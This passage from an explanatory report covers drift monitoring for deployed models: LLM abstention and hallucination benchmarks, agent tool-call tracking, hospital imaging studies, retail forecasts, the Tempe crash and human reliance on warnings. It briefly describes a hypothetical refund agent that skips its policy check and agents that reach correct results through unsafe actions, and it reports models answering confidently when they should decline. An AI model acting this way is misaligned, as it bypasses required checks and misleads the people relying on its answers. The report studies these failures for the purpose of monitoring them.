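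Some services also choose between models according to the prompt. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Claude Fable 5 handed 9% of the questions in a knowledge test to another model, Opus 4.8. If customers start asking more questions that trigger this handover, the second model will answer more of their questions even though the provider has changed nothing. The fixed prompts would not reveal this change unless they included such questions.

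Companies that buy access through a reseller also risk being served a cheaper model, because the reseller can save money by substituting one. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit that compares the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, using questions near the limit of the genuine model's knowledge. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates what fraction of requests a reseller diverts to another model.

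### Whether language models decline questions they cannot answer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked necessary details, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Others had answers that had changed since the models were trained. The researchers made some questions by deleting the background from ordinary mathematics and science problems. They measured how often each model abstained, which included expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing.

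Models nearly always abstained on one dataset and almost never on a medical one. In the Llama family, models with 405 billion parameters did little better than those with 8 billion. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even though their written reasoning often expressed doubt. On questions whose answers had changed since training, more accurate models tended to abstain less. Another language model judged whether each answer counted as abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

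Those models are now old, but newer small models have the same problem. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examined 30 combinations of model and dataset, and found that the models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions on average, with 11% for one Qwen model and 41% for one Gemma model. But the models' internal signals separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same gap between internal signals and answers in reasoning models. A team that runs its own model could use those signals to score each prompt, but a customer who receives only text cannot.

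For the leading commercial models, the best recent evidence comes from a test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics with the help of an automated question generator, and told models to answer only if they were confident. They used two measures:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

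In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 31% wrongly. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79% of answers correct, which implies about 12% wrong.

Most of this progress came from greater knowledge. On the questions it did not get right, Claude 4.1 Opus gave a wrong answer rather than declining about 49% of the time, compared with about 57% for Fable 5.2. The comparison is rough because the newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. Other models decline to answer much more often. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%, so a low rate does not show that a model has much knowledge.

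How often a model declines to answer can also change between versions. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 had a better net score than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. If a company passes a case to a person whenever the assistant says it does not know, such an upgrade could send fewer cases to people while more of the remaining uncertain answers are wrong.

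A company can test for this by giving each new version the same mix of questions it should answer and questions it should decline. Both kinds are necessary because a model that declined everything would have had a net score of 0 in the November 2025 test and placed fourth among 36 models. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) avoids this problem by using 8,220 prompts selected from *AbstentionBench*, 45% of which are unanswerable.

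### When a second model supplies the labels

People cannot check thousands of an assistant's free-text answers a day, so teams often have a second language model grade them. If the grades fall, the assistant may have got worse, the questions may have become harder, or the grading model may have changed. The prediction-powered monitor described in the previous section uses a few true labels to correct the grading model's mistakes.

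Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested it on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions on general knowledge, medicine and social situations. From step 200, they gave it questions that a larger model had also got wrong. This changed the inputs but not the deployed model. Using provisional answers from a second model triggered the alarm about 30 steps earlier.

When the monitor gave the provisional answers full weight, the weakest of the five second models brought almost no improvement, and the alarm came at step 528 on average. With the strongest, GPT-4.1, it came at step 461. Adjusting the weight for each second model made the alarm come a further 11 to 21 steps earlier.

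The correction still works if the second model drifts, provided that the same version labels both sets of cases. In the earlier example, the estimate was 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%, where 15% is the true error on the labelled cases, and 12% and 11% are the rates of disagreement with the provisional labels. If an update made the second model more lenient and these rates fell to 7% and 6%, the estimate would be 7% + (15% − 6%), which is still 16%.

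If the team had kept the old provisional labels for the labelled cases, it would have calculated 7% + (15% − 11%) = 11% and might have missed a harmful shift. With no true labels, it would have seen disagreement fall from 12% to 7% and concluded that the assistant had improved.

Drift in the second model can still delay an alarm. If its new labels are less closely related to the real errors, the estimate becomes noisier, and the weight takes time to adjust because the researchers set it from the latest 60 steps. A team can check the second model by having it regrade a stored set of answers, as Li did in the experiment on repeated testing. Since the answers stay the same, a lasting change in their grades must come from the second model or its instructions.

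### Retrieved documents and tool calls

Many assistants search a library of documents before they answer. Naveed and colleagues advise checking this search separately from the answer, because otherwise a team cannot tell whether a poor answer came from missing documents, irrelevant ones or the model's misuse of good ones. The team can track how closely the retrieved documents match each question and how often the search finds nothing suitable.

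If customers' questions start to match the documents in the library less closely, customers may be asking about a new product, or someone may have deleted part of the library. Repeating a fixed set of searches helps to distinguish these causes, because the results change only if the library or the search software changes. A document can match a question well and still be wrong, as when a question about refunds retrieves an outdated refund policy.

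Updating the model that computes the embeddings can also look like drift. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that people who build classifiers on embeddings typically assume the embeddings will stay stable when the underlying model is updated. After an update, a team has to recompute the embeddings of its reference prompts and documents, or every new input may seem unfamiliar.

In an agent, a language model carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. The final answer can look fine even if the agent repeated steps needlessly or, as Naveed and colleagues note, reached a correct result through an unsafe action. The team therefore needs to record the sequence of tool calls, and can check whether each call follows another more or less often than in earlier runs.

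Suppose a refund agent normally looks up the order, checks the policy and then pays the customer. It skipped the policy check in 6 of 200 reference runs and in 18 of 200 recent ones. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model may have changed, the policy tool may be returning errors, or more customers may have cases that need no check. The sequence of calls would still look normal if the agent paid the wrong customer, so the team should also record each call's details and result.

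To find the cause, the team can replay fixed tasks in a test environment where the tools return the same recorded responses each time. If the agent still skips the check more often than before, the model or its instructions have changed. Each task needs several runs because an agent's choices can vary, and the test should count runs rather than individual calls because the calls within a run depend on each other. There is little evidence on how well such monitoring works. Naveed and colleagues found that for generative AI the evidence came mostly from practitioners' publications and vendors' claims, so a team should first measure the false alarm rate on its own unchanged agent.

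## What monitoring has found in hospitals and other live settings

Most of the results so far come from benchmark datasets or simulations, where researchers decide what changes and when. In a hospital or a business, the data changes without warning. One of the most detailed studies of real data covers chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived.

### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

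Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Ontario. They used a classifier for 14 conditions and took the correct answers from software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports.

Because of the pandemic, hazy patches in both lungs went from uncommon to frequent on the X-rays, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. To see whether a monitor would have detected these changes, the researchers replayed the records in chronological order. They repeatedly compared 500 recent X-rays with 500 older ones, leaving a 30-day gap between the two periods. They combined the classifier's output probabilities for each image with features from an autoencoder, then ran an MMD test on the combined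 values to compare the two groups.

The classifier's average AUROC across the conditions hardly changed. The test on images and outputs detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Some delay was unavoidable because each sample covered at least a month and the earliest pandemic samples contained few COVID-19 patients.

The older sample also moved forward in time, which is why the end of the wave counted as a change. This kind of monitor stops raising alarms once both samples come from the new conditions, even if the model still performs poorly under them. A team that wants the warnings to continue also needs a fixed reference sample.

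### Which changes the test could detect

Kore and colleagues also simulated changes in the mix of patients, using samples of 4,000 images. For a "10% increase" in men, they drew 90% of the sample from all patients, as before, and 10% from men only. They tried increases from 5% to 50%. The last two columns below are calculated from this procedure and the groups' original shares.

| Group | Increase at which the test detected the change | Share of patients before | Share after |
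|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| Aged 65 or over | 30% | 62% | 73% |
| Inpatients | 30% | 57% | 70% |

The test seems six times as sensitive to younger patients as to older ones, but the difference is smaller when measured by each group's share of patients. The younger group's share grew by about 5 percentage points and the older group's by about 11. Kore and colleagues first thought the test might detect increases in rare groups more easily, but it detected extra inpatients more readily than extra outpatients, who made up only 19% of patients. They could not explain the pattern and warn that a monitor may protect some groups of patients less well than others.

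The test never detected a change in the sex ratio with 500 images in each sample, but with 4,000 it detected a 40% increase in men. The hospital system produced about 4,000 X-rays a month that met the researchers' criteria, and a smaller hospital might need many months to collect that many. The same researchers detected the change caused by COVID-19 with samples of 500, so the pandemic must have altered the images far more than a change in the sex ratio does.

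A change like this is easier to detect from patient records than from images. If half the patients were men originally, a 40% increase would raise their share to 70%. As with the 70/30 split discussed earlier, 100 patients in each sample would usually be enough to detect that change from their recorded sex. Hospitals already record age, sex and ward, so they can monitor these directly and use the image test for changes that the records don't capture.

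### Was the COVID-19 alarm useful?

Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift and that hospitals should also monitor the data entering their models. In their view, the alarm revealed a clinically important change that the average AUROC did not show.

A steady AUROC can be misleading. The classifier had no label for COVID-19, so a score averaged over its 14 conditions could not count missed cases of the new disease. AUROC also depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can stay level while a change in the base rate makes a larger share of positive results wrong, as in the medical test example. Averaging can also hide changes in the scores for individual conditions. When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. Those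 scores were also very noisy, which makes them hard to use as alarms.

The correct answers may have drifted too, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports and a new disease can change how radiologists write. If they did, the performance measured during the pandemic is less reliable.

The other reading is that the alarm flagged a change that did little harm to the model's performance. The classifier still ranked patients about as well as before on the conditions it was built to find, and the researchers do not identify any patient whose care suffered. Radiologists could see the change themselves, and the alarm came late. This reading reverses the researchers' argument, because if monitoring is meant to prevent harm, hospitals care about performance and drift is only a proxy for it.

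The study can't settle this, because nobody acted on the alarm and the researchers did not check how well the classifier performed on COVID-19 patients in particular. It does support Kore and colleagues' advice to retest the model after a drift alarm when labels are slow or expensive to obtain.

They also describe a case where an alarm helps even though labels are available. Suppose a triage tool's alerts are wrong 8% of the time for men and 20% of the time for women. If men account for 90% of alerts, 9.2% of all alerts are wrong. If women later account for 90%, 18.8% are wrong. A team that keeps checking 90 men and 10 women every month will still measure 9.2%. A drift alarm would show the team that it needs to change its sample.

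Evidence from nearby hospitals suggests that acting on such alarms can help. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) covers 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. A monitor that used no labels detected shifts in demographics, hospital types, admission sources and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor detected drift significantly improved its performance during the pandemic.

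### Control charts on simulated streams of scans

Kore and colleagues compared large samples, which is slow. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, instead tried the charts that factories use to detect when a production line stops running normally. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, they gave each image an out-of-distribution score based on how closely its features matched the average of the reference images, and tracked the daily average score on a CUSUM chart.

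*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), an earlier version by Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, describes the details. The researchers built 60-day streams of 100 images a day from public datasets. In the CT test, the unfamiliar images were slices taken along a different plane of the body from the ones the system expected. They made up no more than 1% of the images in the first month and 3% to 5% in the second. The CUSUM chart detected the change after two days. In a similar test with chest X-rays, where the unfamiliar images included bone X-rays and other scans, the chart detected the change after one day.

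A simpler rule, which flags any day whose average lies more than three standard deviations from normal, did worse. In the CT test it raised a flag on day 37, but the readings then returned to normal. The comparison may be unfair to the simpler rule, because the researchers describe setting its limits from the spread of single images, and an average of 100 independent images varies only about a tenth as much.

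The CT result also depended on knowing in advance what the wrong slices looked like. The researchers trained the feature extractor on labelled examples of both right and wrong slices, and it caught 98% of the wrong ones. An autoencoder trained without those labels caught about 1%. For the chest X-rays, the researchers assumed they did not know in advance what would arrive, and features from a network trained to tell healthy lungs from abnormal ones worked well.

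Children's X-rays were harder to distinguish from adults'. In the earlier version, the detector caught 89% of them and wrongly flagged 11% of adults. If four of a day's 100 X-rays show children, it will flag three or four of those and about ten adults, so only about a quarter of its flags will be right. The CUSUM chart detected the increase in children quickly but had already raised several false alarms. The children's images came from a different collection than the adults', so the detector may have responded partly to differences in equipment. If a hospital's own patients became younger, the change could be harder to detect.

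### A trial in two British hospital trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues installed a monitoring platform at two National Health Service trusts (*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, 2026). "Federated" means that each site processes its own images and shares only summaries. They ran 898 past X-rays at one site and 564 at the other through two commercial products that report findings on chest X-rays. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

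The platform displayed results on a dashboard about 20 seconds after each image arrived, which is evidence that such monitoring is technically feasible. The trial provides much weaker evidence that the alarms are useful.

At the first site, the platform flagged 78 of 898 X-rays (8.7%) as unusual, and most of the 78 had quality problems such as poor positioning or artefacts. But the researchers set the threshold from the same 898 images, at a level that slightly fewer than a tenth of them would exceed, so the method would flag a similar share of almost any collection. The flags may still help staff find bad images, although the researchers did not report how many of the other 820 had the same problems.

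The platform also tracked how often each product reported each finding, using a CUSUM chart adjusted for the patients' age and sex. If a product should report a finding in 10% of similar patients, the chart compares that rate with 18.2%, which doubles the odds. Each positive result adds ln(0.182/0.100), or 0.60, to the running total, and each negative result subtracts 0.10. A separate chart tests for halved odds.

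These charts raised four alarms, three for one product and one for the other. Luis and colleagues set each chart's false alarm rate at about 5% but did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four alarms. Neither company updated its product during the study.

The second site has no such results because the platform kept its raw data for only 30 days and the researchers extracted them too late. They call this an important operational finding. A hospital investigating an incident months later would face the same problem.

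Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the products' output for 180 X-rays over three months. Agreement with the products stayed level at the first site. At the second, it rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions, according to the fitted model. The readers there may have begun to rely on the products too much, or they may have learned when to trust them. The study cannot show which, because it had no correct answers to compare with the output. It also did not evaluate any corrective action.

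### A monitor in routine use at a radiotherapy clinic

Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven uses software to outline organs on scans before radiotherapy. Staff correct the outlines, and a doctor approves the final version. Van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, used these corrections as labels. Their system saves each outline before and after correction and measures the difference in four ways, so it monitors errors directly without waiting months for labels.

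In its first six months of live use, the system compared 3,093 outlines and flagged 93 (3%) as outliers. The team investigated all 93 by hand and traced 12 to human error. They also saved scans from five patients with unusual anatomy, which the manufacturer might use to retrain the software.

The clearest alarm followed a software upgrade after about 15 weeks, when outlines of the humerus, the upper arm bone, began to need larger corrections. The system raises an alarm when nine consecutive outlines of the same organ fall on one side of the usual value. It raised none for the humerus before the upgrade and four afterwards, and the running average moved outside its limits. The upgrade seems to have improved the heart outlines, which had fewer outliers afterwards.

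Staff noticed the humerus problem at about the same time, which confirms the alarm was real but means it gave little extra warning. The other 12 alarms of this type reflected temporary changes within the limits. Some of them may have been noise, because chance could produce up to about six runs of nine on any one measure in a dataset of this size. The researchers have not measured how often the system misses a real problem.

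The corrections are also imperfect labels. The hospital tells staff not to spend time on changes that would not affect treatment, and people who trust the software too much may leave its mistakes in place. Either would make the software look better than it is. Even so, this is the strongest example here of an alarm in everyday care, because the alarm pointed to a specific organ after a specific upgrade and the software's users agreed with it.

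### Sales forecasts with millions of records

Hospitals often have too few images for a sensitive test, whereas large retailers can have so much data that almost any difference is statistically significant. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) describes the monitoring of three models that forecast sales of individual products at individual locations. Solozobov cites this study as a warning about drift tests.

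During March 2022, the researchers compared the models' inputs and forecasts with the training data every day that data were available. They also measured the forecast errors a week later, once the actual sales were known. Every KS test they reported showed highly significant drift, but the forecast errors stayed stable throughout.

The results were significant because the samples were so large. At the 0.05 level, a KS gap of 0.0033 is significant with 332,000 values in each sample, and a gap of 0.0005 is significant with 13.5 million. On one day, the gap between a model's forecasts and those from its training period was 0.065, about 20 times the 0.0033 threshold, yet the two curves looked much alike. The same gap would not be significant at a hospital with 500 values in each sample, where the threshold is 0.086.

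Eck and colleagues therefore also calculated the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The shape of the distributions had changed little by this measure. The team would still need evidence from its own forecasts to decide how low the coefficient can fall before it matters.

The study is good evidence that significant drift can be harmless, but it cannot show that drift measures are useless. The three models were monitored for between one and about three and a half weeks, and their performance never fell. The researchers had hoped to find a measure that predicts failures, and say that the models' good performance hindered the search.

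### How little live evidence there is

These studies are a small sample, but a much larger review by Naveed and colleagues found the same shortage of live tests. They identified 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. The table divides these into academic publications and "grey" literature, which includes preprints, blogs and companies' websites.

| Evaluation | Academic | Grey | Total |
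|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled conditions | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The total partly reflects which sources the reviewers chose to include. Many of the grey sources are product websites, which seldom contain experiments, whereas a third of the academic sources reported a live evaluation. But buyers often have to rely on those websites, whose claims are more about popularity than accuracy. One company says that its tool has monitored more than 10 billion predictions, which doesn't show how many failures it caught.

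Even a live evaluation may not show that monitoring helped. Most evaluations measured model accuracy, changes in data or software speed. Few measured whether staff made better decisions or the organisation got better results. Only two of the 94 sources in the whole review monitored concept drift.

Some hospitals have established monitoring programmes. Luis and colleagues cite one at Stanford and one at the Mayo Clinic, which checks for failures and data drift and collects users' feedback on daily, weekly and annual schedules. Such programmes seem to be uncommon. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) reports, from interviews with people who work with these systems, that most institutions or research groups were using ad hoc methods. The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic medical centre recalled that about five years earlier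 nobody there had monitored anything. The centre's first rule was to check each model at least once a year.

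## How drift warnings support operators' trust and control

A drift alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. The radiologists, drivers and soldiers who use a system must also decide in each case how much to rely on it. A warning can help them decide if it arrives in time and gives them information they can use.

### Calibrated trust

*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) describes calibrated trust as a match between a user's belief that a system will be helpful and safe in a given situation and how trustworthy the system actually is. Both can change over time. When the data drift, a system may become less reliable while its users, after months of good answers, trust it as much as before.

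According to the University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams*, operators who trust a machine too much leave it unsupervised for too long, and those who trust it too little spend so much time supervising it that their other tasks suffer.

Suppose a system is right on 95% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and 2% of its inputs are unfamiliar. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but a user who expects that accuracy on every input will trust it far too much on the unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones.

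| | Share of all inputs | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6.7% | 83% |
| Not flagged | 93.3% | 95% |

A user with calibrated trust would check the flagged answers more carefully but would not reject them all, because about five in six are right. The user would also monitor the unflagged answers. These contain about four-fifths of the system's mistakes, because most mistakes are ordinary errors on familiar inputs.

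### Who acts on a warning, and how quickly

An alarm on a single input concerns a case someone is already handling. A radiologist can look again at a flagged X-ray, and DataEval recommends flagging such predictions for human review. An alarm on a batch does not show which answers are wrong, so it helps little when someone is reading one X-ray. Batch alarms should go to people who can compare weeks of data, find the cause and change the system.

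*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from breast screening. A software update to the mammography equipment changed the images slightly, and the recall rate tripled although nobody had changed the AI model. A radiologist looking at one of those images might have noticed nothing unusual. The remedy was to recalibrate the model's decision threshold for the new software, which a radiologist could not do while reading a scan.

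The table lists the main responses to a warning, with typical timescales.

| Response | When it fits | Who usually decides | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the case | One flagged input, with a person available | The operator | Seconds to days |
| Abstain or switch to a fallback | One flagged input, with no time for a person to check | The system, under a rule set in advance | Less than a second to minutes |
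| Narrow the operating domain | Errors concentrated in one condition, such as fog | The manager responsible for safety | Hours to days |
| Roll back | Trouble that began with an update | The team that runs the software | Hours to days |
| Recalibrate or retrain | A harmful shift with a known cause | The developer, followed by a new evaluation | Weeks to months |
| Withdraw | Serious harm, or errors that nobody can explain | The manager responsible for safety, or the manufacturer | At once |

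The same problem may require several of these responses. A hospital that discovers a harmful shift may have to wait months for a retrained model, so it needs the authority to restrict or stop the system in the meantime. Rolling back the model only helps if the model caused the problem, so it would not have helped with the mammograms, where the update was to the imaging equipment.

The team should decide how to respond to drift warnings before the first one occurs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) says that a system's update strategy should specify what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the underlying problem. It also recommends logging any evidence that the system no longer meets its safety requirements, because such evidence would invalidate the safety case, the documented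 argument that the system is safe enough to use.

In a consensus paper from an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator, Rotalinti and colleagues propose two thresholds, a lower one that triggers a warning and a higher one that triggers an intervention. How fast the team must respond depends on how quickly the drift develops and how much it matters clinically. A sudden, large drift in a system that decides which patients to see first may justify suspending it and notifying the authorities. For a slow, small drift in a screening tool, closer monitoring and recalibration during routine maintenance may be enough.

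One suggested way to find the cause is to check first whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether the labels or their definitions have. This order helps a team choose where to look, but it does not prove what caused the fall. The first step also requires correct answers to compare with the system's outputs, and these may arrive too late to guide an urgent decision.

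### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

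| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other several times | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
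| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | None |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sound |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path but discarded them whenever the object's classification changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It labelled unknown objects "other", treated them as stationary, and counted them as obstacles only when they were directly in the car's path. The software had therefore registered an unknown object several times, but it had no safe response to one.

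Uber's self-driving system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator received no alert when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

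An earlier alert could have given the driver enough time to stop. At about 45 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as this car could on that road needs about 52 metres to stop. The car was about 80 metres away when the software changed its classification for the second time, 4.2 seconds before the impact. Had the alert come at 2.6 seconds, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, the same driver would have hit her at roughly 19 miles per hour. An alert at 1.2 seconds would have come too late for the driver to brake at all. But an alert that sounded at every second change of classification would also sound for many harmless objects, and its value would depend on how often that happened.

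The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, not the lack of an alert. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works, and said that Uber had done too little to prevent it. Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, so its design depended on sustained attention, which people find hard to maintain.

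The car was also within its written operating domain. It was on a mapped route in dry weather, at or below the 45-mile-per-hour limit, and Uber allowed testing at night. If the car had been about to leave the mapped area, the operator would have heard an early alert, then a second as the car began to slow down. But the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which can happen on any mapped road. Ryan and McDermid describe this gap between the domain people write down and the one a system can handle.

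Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying the object, and braked as hard as its limits allowed even when it could no longer avoid a collision. Uber also made the car manufacturer's collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber had switched off, available during automated driving. Most of these changes reduce the need for a person to notice an alert and react within a second or two.

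### Whether warnings improve people's decisions

Even when people have time to respond, a warning may not improve their decisions. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports mixed findings from earlier work on showing people a model's confidence. It also notes that people working with AI typically do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, so they must be overriding some of its correct answers or missing some of its mistakes.

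To see which, researchers often ask people to answer a question, show them the AI's answer and let them change their mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures for this:

relative self-reliance = share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, when they were right and the AI was wrong

relative AI-reliance = share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, when they were wrong and the AI was right

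Both matter because a warning can improve one at the expense of the other. The following invented example has 100 cases of each kind.

| | No warning | Warning that makes people cautious about everything | Warning that picks out the AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong: keeps own answer | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Person wrong, AI right: switches | 70 | 55 | 70 |
| Right final answers out of 200 | 130 | 130 | 145 |

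Both warnings reduce cases of over-reliance from 40 to 25. But the general warning also makes people reject more good advice, so they get no more answers right than before.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a randomised online experiment in which 400 people answered logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated quantities from images. The experiment tested three ways of discouraging over-reliance on AI advice: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on the words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after not relying on it when they should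 have.

The level of detail at which a system marks its uncertainty can also affect how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people made decisions with a language model that marked its uncertainty about individual words or word parts, about relations within the answer, or about the whole answer. Marking individual words or word parts made people agree with the model more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking relations or the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

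Marking relations also made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, although they agreed with the model no more often than before. The paper warns that people may rely on the model's account of its own uncertainty instead of checking elsewhere. This risk is serious with OOD warnings because people may take the lack of a warning as evidence that an answer is safe. In the example at the start of this section, a user who checked only the flagged answers would miss about four in five mistakes.

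Vaguer warnings do not necessarily improve people's decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. In another study it reviews, displaying the AI's confidence did not improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about.

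Human review of flagged cases helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on those cases, or can at least tell which of its answers are wrong. In the earlier example, the system is right on 83% of flagged inputs. A reviewer who is right on only 75% of them, and who always replaces the system's answer with their own, would make the results worse. A team can test reviewers before deployment by giving them a sample of flagged cases with known answers.

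A large online experiment that included out-of-distribution (OOD) images had more encouraging results. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang and Kamali (2024) had people label photographs with help from an AI. Some saw the AI's single best guess, some saw a fixed number of its top guesses, and others saw a prediction set, a list that varies in length so that it contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

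On easy images, people who saw prediction sets were no more accurate than those who didn't, and sometimes less accurate. On out-of-distribution (OOD) images, the sets helped somewhat, especially when they were small. Small sets leave few options to consider, while large ones indicate that the AI is unsure, so the benefit may have come more from narrowing the choice than from warning people about unfamiliar images. The 90% coverage guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so it does not generally hold for OOD images.

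People may also need help deciding how much to change an answer, as well as whether to change it. *Warnings and Endorsements*, a study of predictions on familiar and outlying cases, starts from the hypothesis that people adjust an AI's predictions too similarly in both kinds of case. Suppose a sales forecast is accurate in ordinary weeks but 30 units too low during festivals. A manager who adds 10 units every week makes the ordinary forecasts worse and leaves the festival forecasts 20 units too low. A warning shown only in festival weeks could help, but only if the manager then adds much more in those weeks and nothing in the others.

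The evidence suggests that a general reminder that AI makes mistakes is a poor substitute for specific information about the case. But it comes from online studies that used LSAT questions and photograph labels. In a hospital or a car, the same person may see hundreds of warnings over several months, and we can't infer much from these studies about how people's responses will change as false alarms accumulate.

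### When people stop checking alarms

People have good reason to ignore alarms that are rarely right. In the earlier traffic-camera example, only 11% of flags were right when 1% of the photographs showed tractors. At that rate, operators check about nine flags for each tractor they find, which is worthwhile only if finding a tractor justifies that much work. If only 1% of flags are right, they check about 100, and someone with other urgent work may reasonably decide that finding one tractor doesn't justify the effort.

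The protection a detector gives therefore depends on the people as well:

share of unfamiliar inputs handled = share flagged × share of those flags that people check properly

A detector that flags 60% of unfamiliar inputs protects against only 30% of them if staff check half of its flags. If a stricter threshold flags only 50% of them but staff check 90% of the flags, protection rises to 45%. These numbers are invented, and a team would have to measure its own. It can record how often staff open a flagged case, how long they spend on it and how often they change the answer. It can also insert a few cases with known answers to see whether staff catch the system's mistakes.

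Suppressing alarms also has drawbacks. When the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alert, it ended the false alarms but also lost any useful warnings. Uber added a one-second delay to reduce the harm from false alarms, but in Tempe the delay used up most of the time left after the software had recognised the emergency. A less drastic option is to match the alarm to how certain the detector is. A car could slow down gently for a moderately suspicious object, which causes little disruption if the object is harmless, and brake hard only when danger is nearly certain.

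Batch alarms can be less frequent and still useful because they don't require a reaction within seconds. A team might combine a week's minor flags into one report and interrupt people only when drift crosses the higher of two thresholds. That delay would be dangerous for a single-input warning in a moving car, but acceptable for a slow change in a clinic's patients.

### How the US military approaches monitoring and trust

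Military systems often stay in service for a long time in places their developers could not fully anticipate. For planning purposes, DataEval assumes that systems with long service lives will face distribution shift, and it lists changing missions and targets among the causes. Its tools for batches and single inputs share some techniques but give people different information.

One of the software's detectors checks a single image by measuring the errors an autoencoder makes in rebuilding it. Large errors suggest that the image is unlike the training data. The software can also display the error at each pixel, which shows an operator whether the unusual part is a damaged corner of the sensor or the vehicle they are trying to identify. It can divide a data stream into successive blocks and flag individual ones, which helps engineers find when a change began.

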